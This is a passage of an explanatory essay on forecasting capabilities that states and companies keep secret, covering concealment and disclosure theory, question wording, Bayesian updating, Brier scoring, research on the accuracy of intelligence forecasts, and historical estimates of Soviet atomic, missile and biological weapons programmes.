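# Forecasting capabilities that their owners keep hidden

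## What a hidden capability is and which quantity to estimate

A hidden capability is something an actor can do and tries to keep secret from outsiders. The actor may be a state with a hacking tool or a covert weapons programme, or a company with an AI model that only its staff can use. One example is Fast16, a sabotage program whose most probable target was Iran's nuclear weapons work. A timestamp in the code suggests that its makers had built it by August 30, 2005. Outsiders first saw its name in 2017, in a leak of tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and two researchers announced in April 2026 what they thought it did, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

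People who plan defences or write rules can't wait twenty years for that kind of answer. They have to estimate what exists now from evidence that arrives late and that someone has usually filtered.

### Four quantities

A lot of confusion in such estimates comes from treating four quantities as one. The capabilities an actor *holds* are all those it could use if it chose to. It has normally *used* only some of them. The *detected* capabilities are those that a victim, rival service or security company has noticed, though whoever noticed may tell nobody. Only the *public* capabilities are visible to anyone who looks.

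Fast16, a sabotage program, was built, first used and discovered at different times. Its makers had it by August 2005, but outsiders don't know when they first used it. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* puts an attack in 2005, while Zero Day treats the date as unknown and takes the program's mention in the NSA's tool only as a sign that somebody deployed it. In October 2017, an unknown person uploaded a copy to a public library of suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, found it there two years later, but for years he couldn't work out its purpose. The owner is still not public. When reporters for NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* asked the NSA and the CIA whether the program was theirs, the agencies neither confirmed nor denied it.

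An invented timeline makes the differences easier to see. Suppose country A gains capability X in January 2018 and first uses it in June 2019. A victim notices in September 2022 and keeps quiet. In March 2024 a university group with no link to country A publishes a way of doing X, and in February 2025 a newspaper reports what country A did to the victim. Suppose also that someone asks "does country A have X?" on four different dates.

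| Date of the question | Held? | Used? | Detected by an outsider? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2019 | yes | no | no | no |
| January 1, 2020 | yes | yes | no | no |
| January 1, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| January 1, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two forecasters who disagree in January 2023 may both be right if one means the first column and the other means the last. The durations also differ. Country A's *lead*, the time between first holding a capability and its independent appearance in public, is 74 months. The *disclosure lag*, the time between first use and outsiders learning of that use, is 39 months for the victim and 68 for everyone else. Using the 39 months to estimate the lead would understate it by almost three years.

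The same distinction applies to the world as a whole. The *held frontier* is the most that any actor can do at a given date, whether or not outsiders know it, and the *public frontier* is the most that outsiders can confirm someone can do. In the example, the public frontier reaches X in March 2024, eleven months before anyone reads about country A. The public frontier can never exceed the held frontier, so it is a useful lower bound, but it is little help in estimating the size of the gap. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that people at antivirus conferences used to discuss state hacking operations of this kind as a theoretical possibility. That changed with the discovery of Stuxnet, the US and Israeli program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. By then Stuxnet had been inside Iran for three years, and Fast16 was even older.

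### Why owners hide, and when they reveal

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capability" only for a capability that exploits a weakness in the adversary and may stop working altogether once the adversary learns of the weakness and repairs it. It gives the example of alleged US efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea understood which flaws those efforts relied on, it could fix them. Most military capabilities benefit from secrecy but don't depend on it, as with a new tank that still works after the enemy has read about it.

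This is why the actors best able to do something often say the least about it: they have the most to lose from a repair. But a capability can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The essay's title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any nuclear attack but tells nobody that it exists. An owner who merely claims to have a secret weapon will probably not be believed, and one who proves it gives the rival a chance to respond.

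Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in long peacetime rivalries can have good reason to reveal hidden capabilities, whereas earlier scholars had mostly concluded that they have little. States weigh the political gain from revealing a capability against the military effect they could lose. Much of the decision depends on whether the owner has another way to do the same job and how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter the capability. States reveal more when they can replace what they risk and when the rival's countermeasures look weak or slow.

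Long explained the reasoning about timing in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview. In a major war, states use what they have. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but unless the owner can lock in the gain, the rival repairs the weakness and returns two years later. Peacetime competition gives the owner time to secure a lasting gain, for instance by persuading the rival to spend its money elsewhere. The point about crises is open to dispute. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jensen writes that a state in a crisis might well reveal a capability as a substitute for direct military action, to lower the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

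Two examples from the 1980s show how the two variables are supposed to work. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command. It was hard to replace and apparently easy to counter, and Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying. Green and Long suggest this was an easy choice because the intercept method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

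Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, where the capability stayed roughly the same in kind but the policy on revealing it changed. In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track these submarines secret because it had few other sources of such good warning of a major war and expected the Soviets to fix the problem if they learned of it. Then a spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker revealed the capability to Moscow, so for some time it was detected but not public. The Soviets changed their submarine programme, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. By the 1980s American officials believed that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines whatever they knew, and US admirals began to discuss tracking in open testimony to Congress. One former policymaker told the two researchers that the aim was to show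 the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The case fits the theory well, but it is only one case, and its causes are complicated. Long credits the spy ring with the Soviet decision to keep submarines close to home. Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, also points to longer-range missiles, improving Western methods and an old Soviet preference for defence in *Article Review 145*. A more awkward problem is that researchers can test a theory of secrecy only on secrets that got out, and more archival work would not fix this. If some states concealed replaceable capabilities out of habit or for bureaucratic reasons, and those capabilities never surfaced, the record would make states' behaviour look more orderly than it was.

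Both variables describe an owner facing one rival, but technology also spreads to others. David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who study nuclear weapons policy, responded to the article by discussing diffusion risks, and Green and Long replied in the same journal (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*). Diffusion matters to a forecaster because a disclosure can change the quantity being estimated. Once third parties know that something is possible, some of them will try to build it, so the capabilities that exist a few years later may depend on what one owner chose to show.

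### What the visible part leaves out

If owners choose what to show in this way, the visible capabilities are not a random sample of those that exist. Jensen's report, as republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), argues that the record of military history is uneven and prone to sampling bias because most states conceal or exaggerate their power.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. A state holds twenty capabilities. Ten are replaceable and hard to counter, and it reveals eight of them. The other ten are unique and easy to counter, and it reveals one. Outsiders see nine capabilities, of which eight (89%) are replaceable, although only half of all the state's capabilities are. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because a state with two hundred capabilities that revealed the same share of each kind would produce the same 89%. A forecaster who averages over known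 cases learns what kinds of capabilities states are willing to show. The distortion is probably worst near the held frontier, since a new capability is often, at first, its owner's only way of doing the job.

A capability is sometimes less impressive than it appears. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked stronger than they were because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, in plain view, while American ships stored better missiles inside the hull. Owners can also reveal that a capability works but hide how. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the method, and in 1988 the CIA still saw no sign of a Soviet system to counter them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats choices about what to reveal, how and when as a tool of long-term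 competition in their own right. Forecasters need to treat such staged disclosures as a separate kind of evidence.

Owners don't control the whole filter. Walker's spying and the theft of the NSA's tools both exposed things that their owners would have kept, and what outsiders can detect depends on physics and budgets as much as on anyone's wishes. Enriching uranium takes large plants or leaves traces that inspectors can measure, whereas a state can do the final work of assembling a weapon in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, offer a simple way to think about the balance. They write P(t) for a would-be nuclear state's ability to evade detection at time t and D(t) for the world's ability to detect it, and define a relative advantage index:

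RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The two researchers start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detectors have the advantage. P then rises along a smooth S-curve, driven by commercial technology, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis. The units are arbitrary, and the researchers present the index as an aid to thought, not a prediction. If P climbs to 60 before the next step in D, the index reaches +10 and outsiders will catch fewer programmes, even though no state has changed its intentions. The share of secret programmes discovered in one decade is therefore a poor guide to the share that will be discovered in the next.

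### Wording a question that can be settled

Two people could see all the files and still disagree about whether country A can find country B's missile submarines, because "find" could mean locating one submarine or most of them, and doing so once by luck or on demand.

Holmes complains that even specialists use "capability" to mean a piece of hardware, and points to the Pentagon's own definition, under which a capability is the ability to carry out a task under specified conditions and to a specified level of performance. A tank is not a capability. This is more than pedantry for a forecaster, because proof that a tool exists is much easier to come by than proof that it works. Holmes adds that a weapon whose owner keeps it completely secret may do badly in action, since its users never get to practise with it under realistic conditions. So a good question has to say how reliable the performance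 must be, and it also needs an actor, a date and a rule about evidence. Here is a better version:

> On December 31, 2030, will country A's navy be able to locate at least half of country B's ballistic missile submarines then at sea, to within 10 kilometres and within 24 hours of an order, in at least eight attempts out of ten? Declassified records, an official history, or sworn testimony from officials with access to the programme will settle the question, if either government releases them before the end of 2050. If neither does, the question closes without an answer.

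As worded, the question is about what country A holds. A question about the public quantity would be about whether a specified kind of source will have reported the ability by a given date. That question can be settled sooner, and is fine as long as nobody later treats the result as an estimate of what country A holds.

The phrase "with access to the programme" is there because governments also keep capabilities secret from their own officials. Green and Long describe how the United States splits such programmes into compartments, so that very few people, most of them senior and busy, have a full picture. Even in classified war games, many participants know a capability only as "magic pixie dust", as one of them put it. An official may therefore honestly deny knowing about a capability that their own government has.

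The last sentence of the question rules out counting silence as a no. But the questions that do get answered could then be skewed towards yes, because a government may be more willing to release proof of a success than of a failure. Scoring forecasts when the truth comes out late, or only in part, is a separate problem.

### Updating and scoring

*Bayes' rule* tells a forecaster how far to move when new evidence arrives. In its handiest form it uses odds:

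odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that a state has some weapon, and the state then announces that it has it. If such a state would announce a real weapon 60% of the time and an imaginary one 20% of the time, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. For a state that tends to hide real weapons and boast about imaginary ones, the figures might be 20% and 40%. The ratio is then one half, and the same announcement lowers the probability to 11%. The ratio therefore depends on the owner's habits of disclosure, and a forecaster who leaves them out implicitly assumes that the owner doesn't choose what to disclose.

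Judging a forecaster takes many questions. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 100 claims that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70 should turn out true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. If three claims in ten are true, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who says 80% for the three true claims and 10% for the seven false ones discriminates well.

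The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the ten claims above, the person who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.019.

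## How accurate intelligence forecasts have been when scored

Intelligence services rarely score their own forecasts. According to *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, the US intelligence community has never done so systematically. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried to count the right and wrong judgments in the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint view of the US agencies, but gave up. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), he put the number of judgments at 25,000 or more. Many were impossible to check because the facts never came out, and he thought most of the rest were too easy for a high score to mean much.

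Researchers have scored several thousand intelligence forecasts. The accuracy they found ranges from excellent to worse than a coin toss, and much of that variation comes from which questions they studied and which cases they were able to score.

### The Canadian record

The best results come from fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. In internal drafts, they gave most of their forecasts a probability, choosing from nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 of these forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. One forecast, with the names removed, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six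 months.

In 94% of cases the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The outcome variance, 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall percentage of events that happened as the probability every time. The analysts' discrimination reduced this by 0.182, so their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes. Imperfect calibration added back 0.016. The best political experts in a well-known study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20% of the variance, though they were answering different questions.

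The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, even though people are usually more overconfident on harder questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts grow cautious when they have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

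Leaving out some forecasts improved the analysts' Brier score. Of their 2,315 unconditional forecasts, about 16% had no number, because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to translate, and about 20% of the others had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes included the vague forecasts at 50%, the score rose to 0.097. When they instead included the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, coding those outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, it rose to 0.090.

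The second check is more lenient than it looks because it scores ambiguous cases against an outcome of 0.5, which gives a 90% forecast a score of 0.16. If the true answer is either yes or no, with equal probability, the same forecast scores 0.41 on average. Treating all the ambiguous cases that way would put the overall score at roughly 0.13 or 0.14. Partial marks may be fair for a loosely worded forecast about a political trend that half came true, but whether a secret weapon exists is a yes-or-no question.

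Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013, which used verbal probabilities such as "likely" and again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. They could not code the other 1,609 (44%). They also tested Smith's suspicion that easy topics inflate the score. If Smith were right, the near-certain forecasts, at 5% or below and 95% or above, should have discriminated best, but they did worse than the rest. The key judgments, which reports present as their main conclusions, were as accurate as the general set. These results are decent evidence against the simplest version of Smith's complaint. They can't rule out that the choice of forecasts inflated the score in a subtler way, since analysts had a good deal of freedom over what to forecast about a topic and could stay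 silent where they had no idea.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of research on such forecasts and found them highly accurate but significantly underconfident, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. Accuracy was substantially lower when readers relied on their own interpretation of the analysts' words for probability.

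### Correcting for caution

If a group of forecasters is reliably too timid, someone can correct its numbers afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used this formula:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one and a sets the strength of the correction. Forecasts stay the same at a = 1, and higher values move every forecast except 50% towards the nearer end of the scale. The formula is equivalent to raising the original odds to the power a. Mandel and Barnes tried values of a from 1 to 3 and got the best calibration at 2.2.

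The correction changes a forecast of 75% to about 92%, because 0.75 to the power 2.2 is 0.531, 0.25 to the same power is 0.047, and 0.531 / (0.531 + 0.047) is about 0.92. The nearest value on the unit's own scale is 9 out of 10. The correction lowers the Brier score for that forecast from 0.06 to 0.01 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.56 to 0.84 if it doesn't. It therefore lowers the average Brier score only if events that the analysts put at 75% happen more than about 83% of the time.

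The correction reduced the typical gap between the Canadian analysts' stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes measured this on the same forecasts they had used to choose the correction's single parameter, a. That probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was, although one parameter can't overfit 1,514 forecasts by much. Using the correction elsewhere is a larger risk, and they advise other intelligence organisations against it unless those organisations have studied their own forecasts first.

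*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made over 60,000 judgments. Statements that the officials thought 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time. If they had made every judgment with less certainty, 96% of the officials would have scored better. With a = 2.2, the Canadian formula would make their overconfidence worse by turning their 90% into 99%.

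The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in an online survey, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The Canadians wrote reports on regions they knew well, and managers and often colleagues reviewed each forecast, so their record measures finished work rather than first impressions, as the surveys do. An outsider guessing at a secret programme, with no reviewer and no feedback, is probably more like the officials.

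### Reports against a prediction market

For several years US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, where staff bet points on events and the price served as a probability. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with the agencies' own written analysis on 99 questions drawn from 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each seemed to imply. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the truth, and the analysts' readings of the reports were 0.416 away. The market's newer information explains little of the difference, since the analysts' error fell only to 0.394 when they allowed for events since publication.

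Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. A third of the events that the reports seemed to put at around 70% happened, compared with 27% of those the market put at around 70%. Based on Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering "no" with certainty every time would have produced an average error of about 0.18, lower than that of either method, but would have given no warning of the events that did happen.

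Mandel, one of the two researchers behind the Canadian studies, objected that the readers had mostly reported their own opinions. They had given a personal forecast on each question just before reading the report, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a correlation of 0.52 between these forecasts and the probabilities they imputed to the reports. The market had a Brier score of 0.188, and the readers' personal forecasts scored 0.194 before reading and 0.150 afterwards. Only the imputed probabilities did clearly worse, at 0.252.

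Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that a reader's imputed probabilities and personal forecasts will inevitably correlate somewhat because both are forecasts of the same events. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast, the two lists will correlate closely even if the copying is unbiased. To isolate the bias, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The imputed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.43 with the reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers' forecasts, which suggests, very roughly, that bias accounts for 12% of the variance in the imputed probabilities. They added that they had aimed to score the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers had meant.

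The reply deals well with the correlation but doesn't answer the other half of Mandel's case. If analysts working alone did as well as the market, the study gives little reason to credit the wisdom of crowds. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. The method doesn't always give poor results, though. MITRE's *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes an earlier test in which Lehner and colleagues applied it to ten open-source products, including the key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found reasonable calibration. Stastny and Lehner also thought their 99 questions were unusually hard.

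### Predicting who would seek nuclear weapons

Most of those forecasts were about politics. Researchers have also scored many old estimates of nuclear weapons programmes, a subject closer to hidden capabilities.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined close to 200 US assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the period. The figures below are derived from the accuracy rates in the paper's online appendix.

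| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable assessments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Predicted proliferation that did not happen | 42% | 5% |
| Missed proliferation that did happen | 9% | 8% |

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 1950s, the estimators wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries at least twice each: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. They did much better on the same countries in the 1960s.

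Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and he tests several other explanations. President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before he took office. The first US spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly photographed nuclear programmes outside the countries where the estimates improved. Vaguer language doesn't explain the improvement either, since the share of untestable assessments was somewhat higher in the 1950s. Learning seems a plausible remaining explanation. Still, the early group covers only two years of estimates, and a single mistaken belief about what US allies wanted could have produced many of its errors, so the 43 assessments are weaker evidence than 43 independent ones would be.

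Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, reported a much higher success rate in an article for Good Authority. He compared how well US, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his count, US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

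That last finding seems to contradict the usual view that forecasters overpredict the spread of nuclear weapons. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed projections made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic, with proliferation consistently slower than most experts expected. Independent experts overpredicted more than intelligence agencies did. Miller's figures for 1957 and 1958 are consistent with this.

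The findings differ partly because Miller and Bollfrass counted different things. Miller scored judgments about countries' intentions, many looking up to ten years ahead, whereas Bollfrass's finding about underestimates concerns countries' progress. Agencies can easily overestimate how many countries want a bomb and underestimate how fast the few serious ones are moving. An analyst who counts reactors and trained physicists will find many countries that could build a bomb, and most of those never tried. The period also matters. In Miller's data, false alarms outnumber misses 18 to 4 in the 1950s, but misses outnumber false alarms 13 to 8 in the 1960s. The 1960s ratio is far below ten to one, but it is in the same direction as Bollfrass's finding.

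The success rate also depends on definitions. When Miller used another scholar's list of which countries had pursued nuclear weapons, the share of correct assessments fell to 75%. When he kept only the assessments of outcomes, the share rose to 83%. The choice of cases can matter even more. If 5 countries out of 100 have a secret programme, an analyst who says none of them does is right 95% of the time but misses every programme. A success rate above 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the countries assessed were never seriously suspected.

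Some false alarms may not have been errors. Smith pointed out that a government may act on an estimate and so prevent the predicted event. If Washington pressured an ally because of a warning, and the ally then gave up its plans, a scorer would mark the warning as wrong.

### What carries over to hidden capabilities

Most of the questions in these studies could be answered fairly soon. The administrators of the US prediction market settled theirs largely from news reports and discarded two that they couldn't settle. The Canadian forecasts looked at most about a year ahead. Most questions about hidden capabilities are like the two that the administrators discarded, because the truth may take decades to emerge or never come out. This makes forecasts harder to score and gives forecasters less chance to learn. If Miller is right that US estimators improved by learning from their mistakes, they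 could do so because those mistakes became visible within a few years.

Secrecy also makes capabilities harder to judge. Bollfrass found that estimates tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter, and less accurate for larger and more complex programmes. Hacking tools and unreleased AI models have no comparable inspectors.

The 94% from Canada can't be applied to hidden capabilities either, because the chance that a positive judgment is right depends on how common the capabilities are. Suppose an analyst is right 94% of the time both when a capability exists and when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is then 94/6, or about 16. If only 5% of the suspected capabilities exist, a "yes" raises the odds from 1:19 to about 16:19. The analyst's positive judgments would then be right only 45% of the time, with no loss of skill.

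These studies are more useful to a forecaster for their methods than for their results. Numerical forecasts are clearer to readers and easier to score than verbal ones. The Brier score can be split into discrimination and calibration for any set of questions that eventually get answers. The correction formula is usable too, but forecasters have to get the value of *a* from their own record. Without such a record, it is probably safer to move a forecast towards the base rate than away from it, given the NATO officials' results. Going by these studies, the first error to look for is a false alarm when the question is whether a country wants a capability at all, and an underestimate when the question is how far a known programme has got. The evidence for underestimates comes mostly from Bollfrass's count and covers only nuclear weapons, so expecting one is a weak default elsewhere.

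Smith tried to tally forecasts about secret capabilities. He listed seven important Soviet weapons systems and argued that the estimates had predicted all of them. An estimate of October 1954, for example, said that the Soviets could have an intercontinental missile ready for series production by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and the first became operational in 1960. But Smith had helped write the estimates, and he mostly started from weapons that had appeared, so his list was likely to leave out predicted systems that never did. He also counted the prediction of Soviet heavy bombers as a success. Estimators began predicting them in 1951 after a sighting of a single aircraft, which nobody ever saw again, and Soviet forces received heavy bombers in 1954.

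## How estimates of concealed weapons programmes went right and wrong

Accuracy rates and lists like Smith's count right and wrong estimates, but they don't show how far off the wrong ones were or how the estimators reasoned. Individual cases show this better, provided someone later examined closely what had existed. Enough evidence survives for five well-known failures (three underestimates and two overestimates) and one success from the Second World War.

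### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that it was "remotely possible" for the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The intelligence arms of the State Department, the army and the air force agreed. The estimate had become less accurate as analysts worked on it. In October 1946, with very little to go on, they had said some time between 1950 and 1953, and they then leaned increasingly towards 1953, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

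Soviet secrecy had closed off published research, so the analysts relied on things they thought they could measure, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of it, but there was good evidence to the contrary. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making exceptionally pure calcium for the Soviet Union, soon at 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and it implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

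In July 1948, analysts judged mid-1953, five years away, the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, less than fourteen months after the estimate and nearly four years before that date. The CIA's estimates office repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper of September 20, three weeks after the test, as Burr (2009) found in declassified files. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true if the error is measured from mid-1950, a date his agency had thought barely possible. By Burr's account, spies inside the American project saved the Soviets a year or two, which explains perhaps half of the error at most.

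In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium shipments pointed to two large reactors, but argued that a project of that size could not be real because the estimated uranium reserves could not supply it. They could have concluded instead that the estimate was wrong. The Soviets were in fact already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that reserves were small, and thought the shipments had a 5% chance of happening if reserves were small and a 50% chance if they were ample. The likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of ample reserves lowers the probability of small ones from 90% to 47%, so the Bitterfeld reports should have left even a confident analyst unsure.

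A second inference failed in the same document. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and that "in the worst case" they would move at the American pace from there. The American project took 31 months from that reactor to its first test, so the analysts counted 31 months from June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the absolute lower limit. But the Soviets could move faster than the Americans had, because they had spies, published American reports and captured German scientists, and knew for certain that a bomb could be made to work.

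Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this estimate to conversations in 1945 with the companies that had built the American plants. One DuPont official said that the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant. DuPont's president was more careful, saying they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford if they had the basic plans. Counting from June 1945, they would have finished the plant in mid-1949 or mid-1950 at the earliest. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium and exploded in August 1949, so Groves had heard a fairly good estimate but settled on a much longer one.

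### The missile gap

In the late 1950s US agencies expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States would. Their evidence came from radar stations near a Soviet test range, returning German scientists and a few defectors. Before 1957 they had expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the first Soviet ICBM test and the Sputnik satellite that year, they moved the date to 1958 or 1959, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

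They also forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961. The December 1957 figure below is from Garthoff. The 1960 figures are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figure is from a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, and the September 1961 figure is from the same office's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

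| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Multiple of the true figure (4) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | 125 |
| 1960, army and navy | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 | 37.5 |
| 1960, air force | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 12.5–25 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 2.5–6 |

The first row is the top of a range for a date more than three years away, so it is the least fair test of the estimators. By June 1961 they were estimating the current number, and they were still at least twelve times too high. Satellite photographs and other sources then showed that the Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBMs and were waiting for a better model.

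Many of the errors came from how analysts read ambiguous evidence. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, air force analysts concluded that the missile was finished and already going into service. The CIA, army and navy correctly suspected technical problems. The agencies also assumed that the Soviets would make a maximum effort, which Garthoff attributes to a habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case. Estimators believed that an underestimate could end in disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary.

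This can't be the whole explanation, because the same agencies underestimated other Soviet missiles in the same years. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the number reached 709. Garthoff blames *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that an adversary sees things as one's own side does. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and saw Europe and Asia as peripheral. The Soviets had American bombers and missiles based near their borders and built accordingly. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer than the Americans on ICBMs but also did poorly on the shorter-range missiles. So more data of the same kind would probably not have fixed either error.

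### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but the US government suspected the laboratory. Through the 1980s American officials accused the Soviets of keeping an offensive programme, and they were right that it existed.

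The evidence was thin, though, and some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible. Meselson and colleagues settled the matter in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Western agencies mostly missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the weapons work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and described a programme with tens of thousands of staff. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence that year. Nobody can express the Western error as a simple ratio, because the earlier judgments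 were mainly about whether there was a programme.

Analysts seem to have wrongly assumed that a programme that size would look like a weapons programme. Laboratories and fermenters look much the same from above whether they serve medicine or war. Mirror-imaging probably contributed too. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value, and analysts could easily suppose that Soviet planners had similar doubts.

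### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, US analysts generally thought Iraq was five to ten years from a bomb made with its own enriched uranium. They knew it was trying to buy centrifuge parts abroad, and international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites it had declared.

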